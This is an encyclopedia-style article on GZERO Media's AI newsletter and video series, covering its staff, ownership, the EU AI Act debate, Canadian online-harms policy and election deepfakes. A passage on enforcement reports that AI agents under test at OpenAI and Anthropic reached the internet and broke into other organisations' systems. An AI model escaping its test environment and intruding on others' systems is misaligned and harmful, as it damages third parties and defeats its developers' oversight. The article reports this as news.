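# GZERO AI: GZERO Media's newsletter and video series on artificial intelligence

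## What GZERO AI was and who made it

GZERO AI was a weekly newsletter on the politics of artificial intelligence, with a companion series of short video commentaries under the same name. GZERO Media, a company that covers world affairs for a general audience, launched both at the end of October 2023. The newest edition on its website is dated April 1, 2025. The run began the week President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI and ended ten weeks after Donald Trump revoked it.

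GZERO Media belongs to Eurasia Group, a political risk firm that sells clients advice on how elections, wars and new laws might affect them. According to GZERO Media, Eurasia Group created it as a subsidiary in 2017. The political scientist Ian Bremmer founded both companies and is their president. GZERO Media's other products include a daily newsletter, the public television programme *GZERO World with Ian Bremmer* and *Puppet Regime*, a satire with puppets of world leaders.

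The name GZERO is a play on the G7 and the G20, groups in which leading countries used to seek joint solutions to common problems, while the United States backed the rules of trade and security as a kind of "G1". In a "G-Zero" world, no country or group of countries is willing or able to set the agenda. AI is a natural subject for a company with that outlook because in 2023 nobody had settled which governments, if any, would write the rules for it.

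GZERO Media's launch announcement, *GZERO AI launches October 31st*, posed questions about jobs, the economy, politics and war, as well as "Who will regulate it?" It addressed people who found the subject hard to keep up with, and offered them "perspective on the hype and context on the AI doomers and dreamers". It relied on Bremmer's reputation and on three outside columnists: Azeem Azhar as "weekly data columnist", and Marietje Schaake and Taylor Owen as video columnists.

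### The writers and presenters

The announcement did not mention Scott Nover, who did much of the writing. He was the newsletter's lead writer, with the title of contributing writer. His staff page, GZERO Media's *Scott Nover*, lists earlier jobs at Quartz and Adweek and concurrent work for Slate. Tracy Moran, the managing editor, had worked in journalism for more than twenty years, including at USA Today and Deutsche Welle. According to GZERO Media's *Tracy Moran*, she and her team also handled three other newsletters, so GZERO AI was a small operation with a lead writer and shared editors.

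Schaake sat in the European Parliament for the Netherlands from 2009 to 2019, where she pushed for stricter export controls on surveillance technology. She then became international policy director of Stanford University's Cyber Policy Center. She had also hosted an earlier GZERO series on cybersecurity, according to GZERO Media's *Marietje Schaake*. Owen is a professor at McGill University in Montreal and founding director of its Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy. He was previously research director of Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, according to GZERO Media's *Taylor Owen*. Both presenters came to AI from public policy and the study of media, and their commentary tended to favour regulation.

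Azhar is an investor and the founder of *Exponential View*, a newsletter and podcast about technology and society. His column for the launch week, *You say you want AI revolution*, reviewed ChatGPT's first year. He contrasted the long-standing forecast that AI would take over routine desk work first and leave lawyers and consultants alone with an experiment by Harvard Business School and Boston Consulting Group. The experiment involved nearly 800 consultants, half of whom worked with ChatGPT. Those using it finished typical consulting tasks 25.1% faster on average, and the quality of the work rose by 43% among the weaker half of the consultants. Azhar then discussed who would keep the gains, using the Hollywood screenwriters' strike as an early example of a fight that would recur in other industries.

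It seems to have been the only column Azhar wrote. Apart from that column, GZERO's archive page for Azhar, which opens with *How OpenAI CEO Sam Altman became the most influential voice in tech*, lists only interviews and event appearances. GZERO had also changed Azhar's job title by early 2024, when Matthew Kendrick introduced Azhar as a "guest columnist" in *Azeem Azhar explores the future of AI*. Other columns may be missing from the archive, but a weekly data column would have left more entries there.

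### One week's edition

The items from the newsletter's second week, the week of November 7, 2023, show how the parts of an edition fitted together. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had just hosted world leaders at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit.

The lead article was Nover's *Did the US steal the UK's AI thunder?*. It credited Sunak with getting 28 countries, including China, to sign a declaration on trustworthy AI, but described the document as "more of a statement of intent than anything with teeth". Biden's executive order, issued two days before the summit opened, was more substantial. It assigned government departments work on AI and required companies building advanced models to notify the government and share information about their safety testing. Three experts commented on the order. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think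 tank, wanted it to go further and ban some uses of AI in law enforcement. Brent Skorup of the libertarian Mercatus Center thought it would bring unexpected government scrutiny to modest-sized companies. Dev Saxena, who ran the technology practice at Eurasia Group, called it "extremely comprehensive" and expected it to influence regulators abroad.

A shorter item, GZERO Media's *OK, Doomer* (2023), used that week's public interview of Elon Musk by Sunak to explain a long-running dispute in AI policy between people who worry most about a future catastrophe and those who worry most about existing harms, such as discrimination in hiring software. It argued for addressing both, and quoted the MIT professor Max Tegmark, who said that those who fear catastrophe need the other camp as allies to get safety standards started.

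Then came the list of figures. Each entry in "Hard Numbers" opened with a number, and a few sentences explained it. That week's column, GZERO Media's *Hard Numbers* (2023), had four:

- **1995:** the year of the last new Beatles song before "Now and Then", for which machine learning had separated John Lennon's voice from the piano on a poor cassette recording.
- **100 million:** ChatGPT's weekly users, as OpenAI announced at its developer conference that Monday. The company also counted 2 million developers building on its platform.
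- **$273 million:** the British government's planned investment in an AI supercomputer, which the column pointed out would come from two American firms, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Nvidia.
- **58%:** the share of Americans who expected AI to amplify misinformation around the 2024 presidential election, in a poll by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago. In the same poll 62% of Republicans and 70% of Democrats wanted candidates to pledge not to use AI in their campaigns at all.

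In *Rishi Sunak's first-ever UK AI Safety Summit*, Schaake called the event a "prestige project" and worried that chief executives would crowd out academics and civil society, and that catastrophic risk would dominate the agenda. A week later, her video *UK AI Safety Summit brings government leaders and AI experts together* reported from inside the summit. She largely withdrew her concerns because the programme had left room for discussion of discrimination and threats to democracy, and civil society was well represented. She was less impressed that the United States had announced its own AI Safety Institute right after Britain announced one, and wondered why the two did not work together. She also noted that job losses, which Musk predicted in his interview with Sunak, had barely come up at the summit.

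The lead article, the short item and the video were all about one event, and the list of numbers also touched on it. A newcomer could learn from these pieces what had happened at Bletchley and what people disagreed about, but little about how AI models work. Later editions included some hands-on testing. The newsletter's year-end review, GZERO Media's *2024* (2024), covered trials of AI avatars, synthetic voices, music generators, search engines and fact-checkers, with the verdict that "some were impressive, some not so much".

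### From October 2023 to April 2025

The videos started a day before the newsletter. In the first, which GZERO Media's *GZERO AI* reproduces, Owen said on October 30, 2023 that AI mattered less in the war between Israel and Hamas than many had expected. Israel had gathered enormous amounts of data on Gaza through drones, checkpoints, facial recognition and phone tapping, yet the attack of October 7 still took it by surprise. Owen saw this as a warning about companies that sell predictive tools to police and security services. Owen argued that AI did real harm in the conflict through the algorithms that choose what people see on social media, and that the new enthusiasm for governing AI was drawing attention away from those algorithms. Schaake's preview of the summit followed the next day.

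The series nearly kept to its weekly schedule for about five months. GZERO Media's *GZERO AI Video* page lists 19 videos from October 30, 2023 to March 20, 2024, on subjects from Singapore's AI policy to privacy in children's toys, but only four for the next three months. A later copy of the page adds three more, dated July 2 and October 1, 2024, and March 4, 2025. Owen presented every dated video from May 21 to October 1, 2024. By then Owen also had a podcast, *Machines Like Us*, with the Canadian newspaper *The Globe and Mail*, and the GZERO videos often built on conversations with people like the AI researcher Kate Crawford and the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff.

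These lists are incomplete. GZERO Media's page of Owen's work includes two videos that are missing from the main video list, one on AI and the stock market and another, from after the 2024 US election, on what a second Trump presidency would mean for AI. The counts are therefore minimums, but the drop in pace is too large for a few missing entries to explain.

The newsletter kept up its pace after the videos became less frequent. The archive has 72 items from November 26, 2024 to April 1, 2025, with three to six for every Tuesday except Christmas Eve and New Year's Eve. Their subjects range from chip exports and Trump's staffing cuts to an AI art auction at Christie's.

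Judging by its archive, the newsletter ended with the edition of April 1, 2025, which led with Nover on the cartoons people were making with ChatGPT. That edition was still the newest on GZERO Media's section page in November 2026, and the page has no closing notice. A media kit for advertisers, which lists awards from 2025, still describes GZERO AI as a weekly Tuesday product, most likely because nobody updated it. GZERO Media was still covering AI in late 2026, with articles on the "AI race" and on Chinese models in Europe, and Bremmer was commenting on AI in the video series *Quick Take* and *ask ian*.

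### Evan Solomon, Taylor Owen and the Canadian government

GZERO also changed publishers that spring. Evan Solomon, a former Canadian broadcaster who had been publisher since 2022, announced in March 2025 that he was returning to Canada to run for parliament with Mark Carney's Liberals. In GZERO Media's notice, *Evan Solomon to run for Liberals*, Eurasia Group's chief executive, Maziar Minovi, responded warmly, saying that anyone not "seriously tempted" by the right government job did not belong at the firm. Justin Kosslyn, a former Google product manager and an adviser to Eurasia Group, took over as interim publisher. The notice does not mention the newsletter, and the close timing is not evidence that one departure led to the other.

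Solomon won the seat of Toronto Centre on April 28, 2025 and became Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation on May 13, according to the House of Commons of Canada's *Roles*. *Light, Tight, Right* (2025), by the accountants' body CPA Ontario, describes him as the first person to hold such a post in Canada.

Owen later advised the same government. The University of Waterloo's *Dean Mary Wells named to high-profile task force on AI* (2025) reports that Solomon launched a 26-person task force on September 26, 2025, to help renew the national AI strategy. The Government of Canada's *AI Strategy Task Force* lists Owen among the four members who worked on safe AI and public trust. Owen's *Final Report to the AI Strategy Task Force* cites surveys in which 46% of Canadians trust AI systems and 85% want government oversight of them. It advises against waiting for a separate AI law.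 Owen argued that Canada could do most of what was needed by amending two existing frameworks, the Consumer Privacy Protection Act and the Online Harms Act, with the latter extended to cover AI platforms. The video series had discussed the proposed Online Harms Act in March 2024.

### Money and ownership

GZERO Media gives its newsletters away and earns money from sponsors, partners and branded content, which it produces for paying companies. Its television programme, *GZERO World with Ian Bremmer*, lists the property company Prologis, Cox Enterprises and several foundations and private donors as funders. It is less clear who paid for GZERO AI. The web pages of both the newsletter and the video series carry the label "Presented by", which normally introduces a sponsor, but no name appears in the text beside it.

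Microsoft sponsored other GZERO work on the same subject. *Global Stage*, a series of panels at events such as the UN General Assembly, is a partnership between the two companies that GZERO Media has described as "sponsored by Microsoft". Microsoft was OpenAI's main corporate partner and had a large stake in how governments would treat AI. Even so, at one of these events Azhar asked Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, why the company was investing in OpenAI despite the threat AI posed to democracy. In November 2025 Eurasia Group itself joined Microsoft and the Emirati AI company G42 in presenting a summit in Abu Dhabi, where, according to GZERO Media, Bremmer sat on the *Global Stage* panel.

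The only audience figures are GZERO's own, from the undated GZERO Media kit for advertisers, and they cover the whole company, with no separate subscriber number for GZERO AI. The kit lists more than 350,000 newsletter subscriptions, 7.4 million social media followers and 100,000 podcast downloads a month. According to the kit, 60% of the audience are directors, vice presidents, partners or senior executives, and 72% live in households with incomes above $100,000.

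The ownership matters because those readers resemble the people who buy political risk advice. Eurasia Group benefits when executives come to see AI as a political problem that calls for expert guidance, and a newsletter on the politics of AI encourages that view. The newsletter could also easily use the firm's analysts as sources. Nover's article on the executive order identifies Saxena as a Eurasia Group director and ends with a quotation from Saxena, but its text doesn't mention that Eurasia Group owns the publication. A reader would have to find that in the website's footer. The article's two other experts disagreed with each other and had no stated tie to the firm, so the sourcing was not one-sided. The ownership is more likely to have influenced the newsletter's choice of subjects and its emphasis on governments than its verdict on any particular law.

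## Regulation and the argument over the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is the first comprehensive law on AI. In late 2023, two of the EU's largest countries tried to exempt the models behind ChatGPT and its rivals from it. On November 21, days after the leadership crisis at OpenAI, Schaake (2023) argued in *Is the EU's landmark AI bill doomed?* that exempting them would be a mistake.

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, had published its draft in 2021. The draft ranked AI systems by how risky their uses were. Most uses carried little risk and brought few or no duties. Uses where a mistake could badly hurt someone, such as choosing whom to hire or deciding on social benefits, required precautions in proportion to the risk. The draft banned a few uses outright, such as social scoring. The final law kept this structure. The Commission's overview, *AI Act*, lists exam scoring,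 CV sorting, credit checks and robot-assisted surgery among the high-risk uses.

Foundation models fit this scheme badly because they have no single use to rank. These are large AI models, trained on broad data, that serve as the basis for many separate products. The same model can write a birthday poem for one customer and sort job applications for another. When large numbers of products built on them came onto the market, the European Parliament decided that the law had to cover the technology as well as its uses.

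France and Germany objected in the final stage of the negotiations. Together with Italy, they wanted codes of conduct for the developers instead of statutory rules. France and Germany each had a young company that hoped to catch up with the Americans, Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg. They also had a reasonable argument that the risks lie mainly in how people apply a model. A hospital that uses a model knows far more about what could go wrong there than the company that trained it.

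Schaake argued that regulators should deal with faults in foundation models at the source, because so many products depend on these models that a fault spreads through all of them "like an earthquake". Otherwise, startups and other firms that build on a model could face liability and high compliance costs for problems they had not caused. She proposed tiered rules like those in many other industries, with the strictest duties and closest scrutiny for the most powerful companies.

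The argument works best for faults that a model carries into every product, such as skewed training data or weak security. A startup can rarely find these, while the developer can fix them once for everybody. The argument is weaker for harms that depend on the setting. A model with no defect may still produce bad decisions about who should get housing benefit, and its developer may not know that anyone is using it for this. So Schaake's reasoning supports rules for models as well as rules for uses, which is what she wanted. The tiers also partly answered the worry about competition, since the most powerful companies were nearly all American, though the tiers would spare Mistral only while it stayed behind those companies.

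### The law as adopted

The negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, and the Act entered into force on August 1, 2024. It covers foundation models, which it calls "general-purpose AI models", and divides them into two tiers, much as Schaake had proposed. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, every developer must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report incidents. For systemic risks, the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI.

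A model belongs to the stricter tier if it has "high impact capabilities". The law presumes this when training takes more than 10^25 operations, or ten trillion trillion. The European Commission estimated in early 2025 that training at that scale cost tens of millions, and that only a handful of companies made such models. Computing power is a rough measure of what a model can do. Better algorithms can produce a very capable model below the threshold, and cheaper chips bring more companies above it. The law partly allows for both problems. Under *Article 51*, the Commission can place a model in the stricter tier on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It must also change the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary. The threshold was still 10^25 in the July 2026 version.

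The Act followed Schaake less closely on sparing smaller firms. Developers of foundation models must give information to the companies that build on them, and those companies can report developers that break the rules through a dedicated channel. But a startup that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model still has to meet the high-risk duties itself.

France and Germany also got part of what they wanted. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which most of the leading AI companies have signed. Unlike in the 2023 proposal, the code is backed by legal duties and fines.

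### Delays and the first enforcement

As scheduled, the rules for foundation models applied from August 2, 2025, and the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Office can demand information, request access to a model for testing, require safety measures, impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover and have a model withdrawn from the market. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, from the European Commission, describes technical talks with the companies as the Office's "first tool of choice", with these powers held in reserve.

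The high-risk rules were part of the original design and caused less controversy in 2023, but the technical standards that companies were supposed to rely on to comply were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standards only in October 2026.

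By then the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated July 8, 2026 and known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, had postponed the rules. They will apply to high-risk uses such as hiring and credit from December 2, 2027, sixteen months later than planned, and to AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2, 2028. The omnibus also softened the duty to train staff in the use of AI, banned systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, and widened the AI Office's powers over products that come from the same corporate group as the underlying model.

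The first serious test of the Act concerns the part that France and Germany resisted. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing reached the internet and broke into other organisations' systems. In October the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations by early December. The Act may not apply, however, because it exempts research and the incidents happened during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also questioned whether the law covers a model that escapes before its release.

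These incidents support Schaake's conclusion for a reason she did not give. She worried that faults in a model would spread to the products built on it, but here the model caused the damage with no product involved. A law that covered only uses of AI would have helped little, and the law as adopted may not help much more if the research exemption applies.

It is also unclear whether the AI Office can do the job. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people to supervise these models by 2030. In a later open letter, summarised by Uuk, Pour Demain and two other organisations pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves.

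### Do early rules slow innovation?

The delays strengthened an old complaint that Europe regulates technology before developing its own. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) makes a legal argument that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the omnibus only allowed more time without fixing either problem. Even the amending law describes the burden of compliance as "heavier than expected".

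It attributes that burden to the late standards and to national governments that were slow to set up their authorities. Companies had to prepare for duties without knowing what would satisfy them. That is a good reason to finish the standards before applying the rules, but a weaker reason to have no rules. Nobody can yet measure how much innovation is lost to complying with the high-risk rules, because they have never applied. The prospect of them may still have put off some investors.

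The complaint is less convincing for foundation models. The strictest duties fall on a few companies that can spend tens of millions on one training run, and the cost of assessing its risks is unlikely to stop them. Schaake's point about the supply chain is the best reply. If developers have no duty to find the faults in a model, the work falls on customers who are smaller and know less.

### What else the series asked of regulators

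Schaake did not think new legislation was always necessary. In GZERO Media's *AI regulation means adapting old laws for new tech*, she pointed out that discrimination was illegal before AI, that antitrust rules already mattered, and that governments were already responsible for national security. Speaking from a conference in Montreal in *AI & human rights*, Schaake (2024) made the same case for human rights, which she thought were too often an afterthought. She said national and international law already contained much of what was needed, but governments did not enforce it forcefully enough. She also complained that people who understand AI and people who understand human rights talk in "parallel universes".

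Schaake saw hardly any rules to enforce on military AI, by contrast. The AI Act exempts systems that serve only military purposes. In *AI and war*, in May 2024, she noted that governments kept founding AI safety bodies while paying little attention to war, where a system might misidentify someone as a target for a drone strike. She wanted binding rules. At a summit in Seoul that September, delegates promised to keep nuclear weapons under human control, but GZERO Media's *The tide is turning in the Russia-Ukraine war* describes the agreement as non-binding.

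In *AI policy formation must include voices from the global South*, Schaake made a similar complaint about who takes part in these discussions, saying that debate concentrated far too much on China, the United States and Europe. Africa alone has some 2,000 languages, and it was unclear what AI would mean for their speakers. Harms also differ between countries. In some, false information travels mostly through WhatsApp, so rules for public social media feeds would miss much of it.

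In March 2024, Schaake's *Should we regulate generative AI with open or closed models?* reported from a Princeton workshop on the advantages and drawbacks of closed models and open ones, which anyone can download and modify. The newsletter later covered an attempt to define open-source AI. According to GZERO Media's *What is open-source AI anyway?*, the definition required that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share a system, and Meta disputed it because it wanted its own models to count. The definition matters legally in Europe because the AI Act exempts open models from some paperwork unless they pose systemic risk.

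Her favourite example of how to make policy was Singapore. In *Singapore sets an example on AI governance*, Schaake (2023) praised the government there for gathering experts from many countries and disciplines to tell it which questions to ask before it settled on answers. Two weeks earlier she had told the EU that time was "of the essence". The two pieces of advice are in tension, and the missing standards suggest that Europe would have benefited from more consultation of the kind she praised in Singapore. She also expected in the Singapore video that the AI Act might need another round of talks, but the negotiators finished that week.

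### Liability and Canada's Online Harms Act

Taylor Owen's videos instead approached regulation through the public's encounters with AI. *When AI makes mistakes, who can be held responsible?* (Owen, 2024) recounted the case of Jake Moffatt, who asked Air Canada's chatbot about fares for bereaved travellers after a grandmother's death. The chatbot answered that Moffatt could book and then claim a refund within 90 days, but the airline's policy ruled out retroactive refunds. Before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The airline lost and had to pay about $650. Owen expected courts to reach the same result for carmakers, newspapers and governments that use AI.

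This was an easy case because the airline ran the chatbot on its own website. It is harder to divide responsibility between the company that uses a model and the company that made it. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, told GZERO that liability generally falls on whoever deploys the technology (Stanford Law School, *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI*). The deployer may then have a claim against the developer, depending on how much it has altered the model. Schaake was worried about this burden on smaller firms. Europe has not settled the matter either. In *Why Europe Needs Conversational Liability for AI Harms* (2026), Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, and his adviser Vogelezang still saw a gap in the law on harm done by chatbots.

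*AI and Canada's proposed Online Harms Act* (Owen, 2024), released two weeks after the Air Canada video, covered a bill that the Canadian government had just introduced. Owen explained that it would make social media companies reduce the risk of exposing users to seven kinds of harmful content, including posts that incite violence or encourage children to harm themselves. This duty would apply to product design, especially the algorithms that determine what spreads, and would not require companies to remove every harmful post. They would, however, have to take down intimate images shared without consent within 24 hours, including those made with AI.

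Owen concluded from the bill that governments were struggling to regulate the existential risk of AI, which nobody could define well, and might do better to begin with known harms and the older technologies that spread them. He wanted to start with the platform rather than with the model, as Schaake did. Owen's approach suits fake nude images, which do most of their damage once they circulate, but it would do nothing about an AI agent that breaks into a company's network.

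Canada's Online Harms Act soon drew free speech objections from critics as different as Elon Musk and the novelist Margaret Atwood, according to GZERO Media's *Atwood and Musk agree on Online Harms Act*. The bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. In June 2026 the government introduced a successor, the Safe Social Media Act, with penalties of up to 3% of a company's global revenue. In McGill University's *Taylor Owen on Enforcing the Safe Social Media Act* (2026), Owen rejects the claim that Canada cannot enforce such a law against American companies, since Britain and the EU already have similar rules.

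### Techno-prudentialism

Ian Bremmer had his own plan, which depended much less on any one country's legislation. He set it out in a 2023 *Foreign Affairs* article with Mustafa Suleyman, then chief executive of the AI company Inflection. The article called for five principles of governance and for new global organisations. The two men called their approach "techno-prudentialism", after the macroprudential regulation of banks. GZERO Media promoted the article with a special report in which both explained the plan.

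Ordinarily, bank regulators check whether each bank is sound. Macroprudential regulation covers the whole system, because banks that seem safe individually can still bring each other down. Central banks and international bodies watch for growing risks, and regulators can then make all banks hold more capital. According to GZERO Media, the United States, China and Europe cooperate in the International Monetary Fund, the Financial Stability Board and the Bank for International Settlements despite their conflicts, because finance is too important to let it break. Bremmer and Suleyman wanted comparable institutions to identify and limit the dangers AI poses to global stability without blocking its benefits.

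The plan has a different purpose from Schaake's. A regulator concerned with stability can tolerate considerable harm to individuals as long as the system holds. An unfair hiring tool would matter little to such a regulator, but it was a central case for Schaake. She also put more weight on legal force. In a review of 2023 that GZERO Media reproduces, she contrasted the AI Act, as binding law, with that year's many voluntary codes and statements, including the Bletchley Park declaration. Before the Bletchley Park summit, she had remarked that the British government wanted to avoid regulation.

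The analogy with finance is weak in several places. Bank regulators can measure capital and debt, whereas the EU has had to settle for counting training operations. A banking crisis hurts the country where it starts, so governments have a selfish reason to prevent one, but a country that leads in AI may think its lead is worth some risk. The Financial Stability Board also cannot compel anyone. Its standards have effect because national authorities with legal power over banks apply them. Techno-prudentialism would also need authorities with legal power over AI companies, so it depends on the kind of binding law that Schaake was defending.

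The idea has nevertheless gained some official support. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, and the open letter that Uuk describes urges EU leaders to back it. Bremmer repeated the argument in a later video, *Why AI needs a global referee*. According to GZERO Media, he called the question of who will govern AI more important than whether the United States or China will lead it.

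## Elections, deepfakes and voice cloning

More than fifty countries held national elections in 2024, soon after AI tools made it cheap to copy a person's face or voice. At the start of the year, GZERO AI's contributors expected different things from deepfakes, which are synthetic videos, images or recordings of real people doing or saying things they never did.

In her review of 2023, *AI in 2024* (Schaake, 2023), Schaake warned that billions of people would vote while synthetic media was becoming "really, really hard" to tell from real speech, which gave manipulators new ways to spread disinformation. She also thought the subject was getting too little attention, noting that AI had not come up at all in the recent election debate in the Netherlands, her own country. She left open how disruptive AI would be.

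Azhar was calmer when Kendrick interviewed him a few weeks later. He expected deepfake video to play no significant part in 2024 because it was "just a little bit too soon", as people with bad intentions need time to put a new technology to use. He thought it mattered more how false claims spread and how journalists and politicians behaved. His example, which didn't involve AI, was an explosion at a hospital in Gaza. Within minutes, a news agency reported that 500 people had died. Nobody could have counted the bodies that quickly, but normally reputable outlets repeated the figure.

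### Taiwan and New Hampshire

Taiwan voted on January 13. Owen's (2024) preview of the election focused on Taiwan's chip factories and what a conflict with China would do to them, and did not mention deepfakes.

In *As Taiwan voted, Beijing spammed AI avatars, faked paternity tests* (The Strategist, 2024), analysts at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute identified several attempts by the Chinese Communist Party to turn Taiwanese voters against the governing party. Li's *Seeing is not believing (part II)* traced AI-generated videos that circulated in the last weeks before the vote. The institute judged that the Chinese operations probably had minimal effect, and credited Taiwan's civil society and the government's public warnings.

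*US-skepticism and transnational conspiracy in the 2024 Taiwanese presidential election* suggests another reason. The study used language models and CoFacts, a public fact-checking database, to track misinformation on Facebook, the messaging app Line and the forum PTT. Most of it appeared in China-friendly political groups, whose members probably wouldn't have voted for the governing party anyway.

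A case closer to what Schaake feared came just before New Hampshire's presidential primary on January 23, when voters received phone calls in a clone of Joe Biden's voice telling them to stay home and save their vote for November. GZERO Media's *Deepfakes on are on the campaign trail too* called it the first known use of generative AI to suppress votes in a presidential election. The calls reached an estimated tens of thousands of Democratic voters, according to The Cairo Review's *The Future of Democracy in the Age of Deepfakes*. Steven Kramer, a political consultant, was behind the calls. Paul Carpenter, a magician, received $150 for making the recording with ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning service that costs as little as $5 a month.

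The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telephone and broadcasting companies, responded within weeks. Nover covered its proposal in *Get AI out of my robocalls* and noted that a fake voice is harder to detect on the phone, where everyone sounds a little odd. On February 8 the commission ruled unanimously that a 1991 law on junk calls covers AI voices. Fortune (2024) reported that the ruling allowed the commission to fine companies that use these voices and to block the providers that carry the calls. People who receive such calls can also sue.

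GZERO's article on the robocalls also reported that Donald Trump had told supporters an advertisement showing his gaffes was AI-generated, when the footage was real. Hany Farid, a professor at Berkeley, calls this the "liar's dividend", meaning that once people know convincing fakes exist, a politician can dismiss genuine evidence as fake.

### OpenAI's Voice Engine

That spring OpenAI gave a small group of users access to Voice Engine, a model that imitates voices, while it tested the risks. In a video on April 3, Schaake said the risks were already clear. At a small meeting about a year earlier, she had read out a paragraph of seemingly random text, and a prototype of Voice Engine had then played her own voice over the loudspeakers, saying things she had never said. Since then, criminals had sent parents messages that sounded like their children begging for money, and voice cloning had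 been used for political purposes in New Hampshire.

Schaake accepted that the technology could help people who have lost their voice through illness. But she wanted independent assessment and the same rules for every company, because if one held back, another would eventually release something similar.

The Biden robocall supports her on this. Carpenter used another company's product, which anyone could already buy, so OpenAI's caution could not have prevented it. Her dismissal of the trial is less convincing, because knowing that criminals will misuse cloned voices does not show which safeguards would stop them. A trial could test, for instance, whether a company can reliably check that a speaker has agreed to the copying, and an independent assessor would have to test that too. The commission's ruling, which Schaake welcomed, did not settle the matter either, because it applies to phone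 calls and not to the sale of voice-cloning tools.

### Grok and the autumn campaign

AI companies had made voluntary commitments to prevent election fakes. In February 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, tested Midjourney, ChatGPT and two other image tools with prompts about the US elections. It got past their protections 41% of the time, according to GZERO Media's *AI election safeguards aren’t great*.

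Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had far fewer protections. OpenAI's rules barred users from making images of politicians. Nover wrote about Grok's new image generator that August in GZERO Media's *What the Grok is going on?*, after users of Musk's platform X had posted pictures of Barack Obama threatening Biden with a knife and Bill Gates taking cocaine. Nover conceded that many of Grok's pictures were obvious fakes, but thought that less obvious ones could disrupt the November election, and that reckless companies might make such disruption inevitable.

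Trump had by then posted AI images that falsely showed the singer Taylor Swift endorsing him. They seem to have backfired. Swift endorsed Kamala Harris in September and said the fakes had convinced her to be open about her vote. GZERO Media reported that more than 400,000 people then visited the federal government's voting website.

Federal regulators did little more before the vote. In July the Federal Communications Commission proposed requiring political advertisements on television and radio to disclose AI-generated content. GZERO Media's *Deepfake disclosure is coming for politics* pointed out that the rule would not slow the spread of fakes on social media, where Musk had just shared a video that imitated Harris's voice. The Federal Election Commission declined to regulate deepfakes in advertisements before November. Its Republican members believed it lacked the authority, according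 to GZERO Media.

### Did deepfakes change votes?

On election day in 2024, GZERO Media's *How AI could still impact the US election* said that the impact of AI-generated material "hasn't been widespread". It quoted Scott Bade, a Eurasia Group analyst, who thought the most dangerous period might still be ahead, because people believe false claims more easily when a result is extremely close. After the election, *Will Donald Trump let AI companies run wild?* concluded that AI disinformation had not disrupted it as many experts had feared. Trump's win was clear by the next morning, so the election provides little evidence of what deepfakes could do during a disputed count.

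Researchers have mostly agreed with the newsletter. Their evidence covers how people used deepfakes and how many others saw them, which is easier to measure than an effect on votes. Atlantic Council (2024) observed in October that people treated most deepfakes like memes and not as credible evidence. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), a study of Taiwan and India, reports that attempts to pass off invented events as real were rarer in 2024 than researchers had expected, with several important exceptions. It also found a wider range of uses than journalists and fact-checkers had anticipated. GZERO AI had noted some of these uses in March 2024: a former prime minister of Pakistan used AI to campaign from prison, and AI helped give a hardened defence minister in Indonesia a cuddly image.

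The clearest figures come from *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues, 2025), which looked for AI-generated images in posts on several social platforms. It classed 5.9% of the election-related images as deepfakes. The share was 9.2% for right-leaning accounts and 3.9% for left-leaning ones. Most of the deepfakes were harmless or had nothing to do with politics, and the harmful ones received 0.1% of all views on X. Realistic fabrications were less common but drew more engagement. These percentages are approximate because detection is imperfect. Still, with so few views, the harmful deepfakes are unlikely to have had a large effect on the national result, unless those views were concentrated among undecided voters.

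Azhar's forecast was therefore right, though probably because of his point about distribution rather than because it was too soon. A fake has to reach a lot of people who are ready to believe it, and few did. The tools were already good enough. In January 2024, GZERO Media quoted the computer scientist Siwei Lyu as saying that a decent fake video took 45 minutes to make. It also reported that Brad Thomas, a Georgia state legislator, spent about $50 on a convincing recording in which two opponents of his bill against political deepfakes appeared to endorse it, and that the bill passed its committee by eight votes to one. If time had been the main obstacle, deepfakes should have mattered much more by 2025, and in Canada they did not.

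Schaake's concern extended beyond who won to AI's effect on public debate, where she has a stronger case. According to *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026), research shows that deepfakes are more likely to erode trust in elections and the media than to change how voters see a particular candidate. GZERO Media reported that Teresa Hutson, a Microsoft vice president, made the same point at a *Global Stage* event after the 2024 election, saying that people had become "less confident in what they're seeing online". It is hard to know how much of this distrust comes from the deepfakes rather than from a year of warnings about them.

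The newsletter was still testing safeguards in its last edition, when Nover found in *What we learned from a week of AI-generated cartoons* that ChatGPT's new image generator had only weak protections against misleading political pictures. The article also described a White House post, not meant to fool anyone, that used the cartoon style popular that week to show a real woman crying after immigration officers had detained her.

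### Harm to the people depicted

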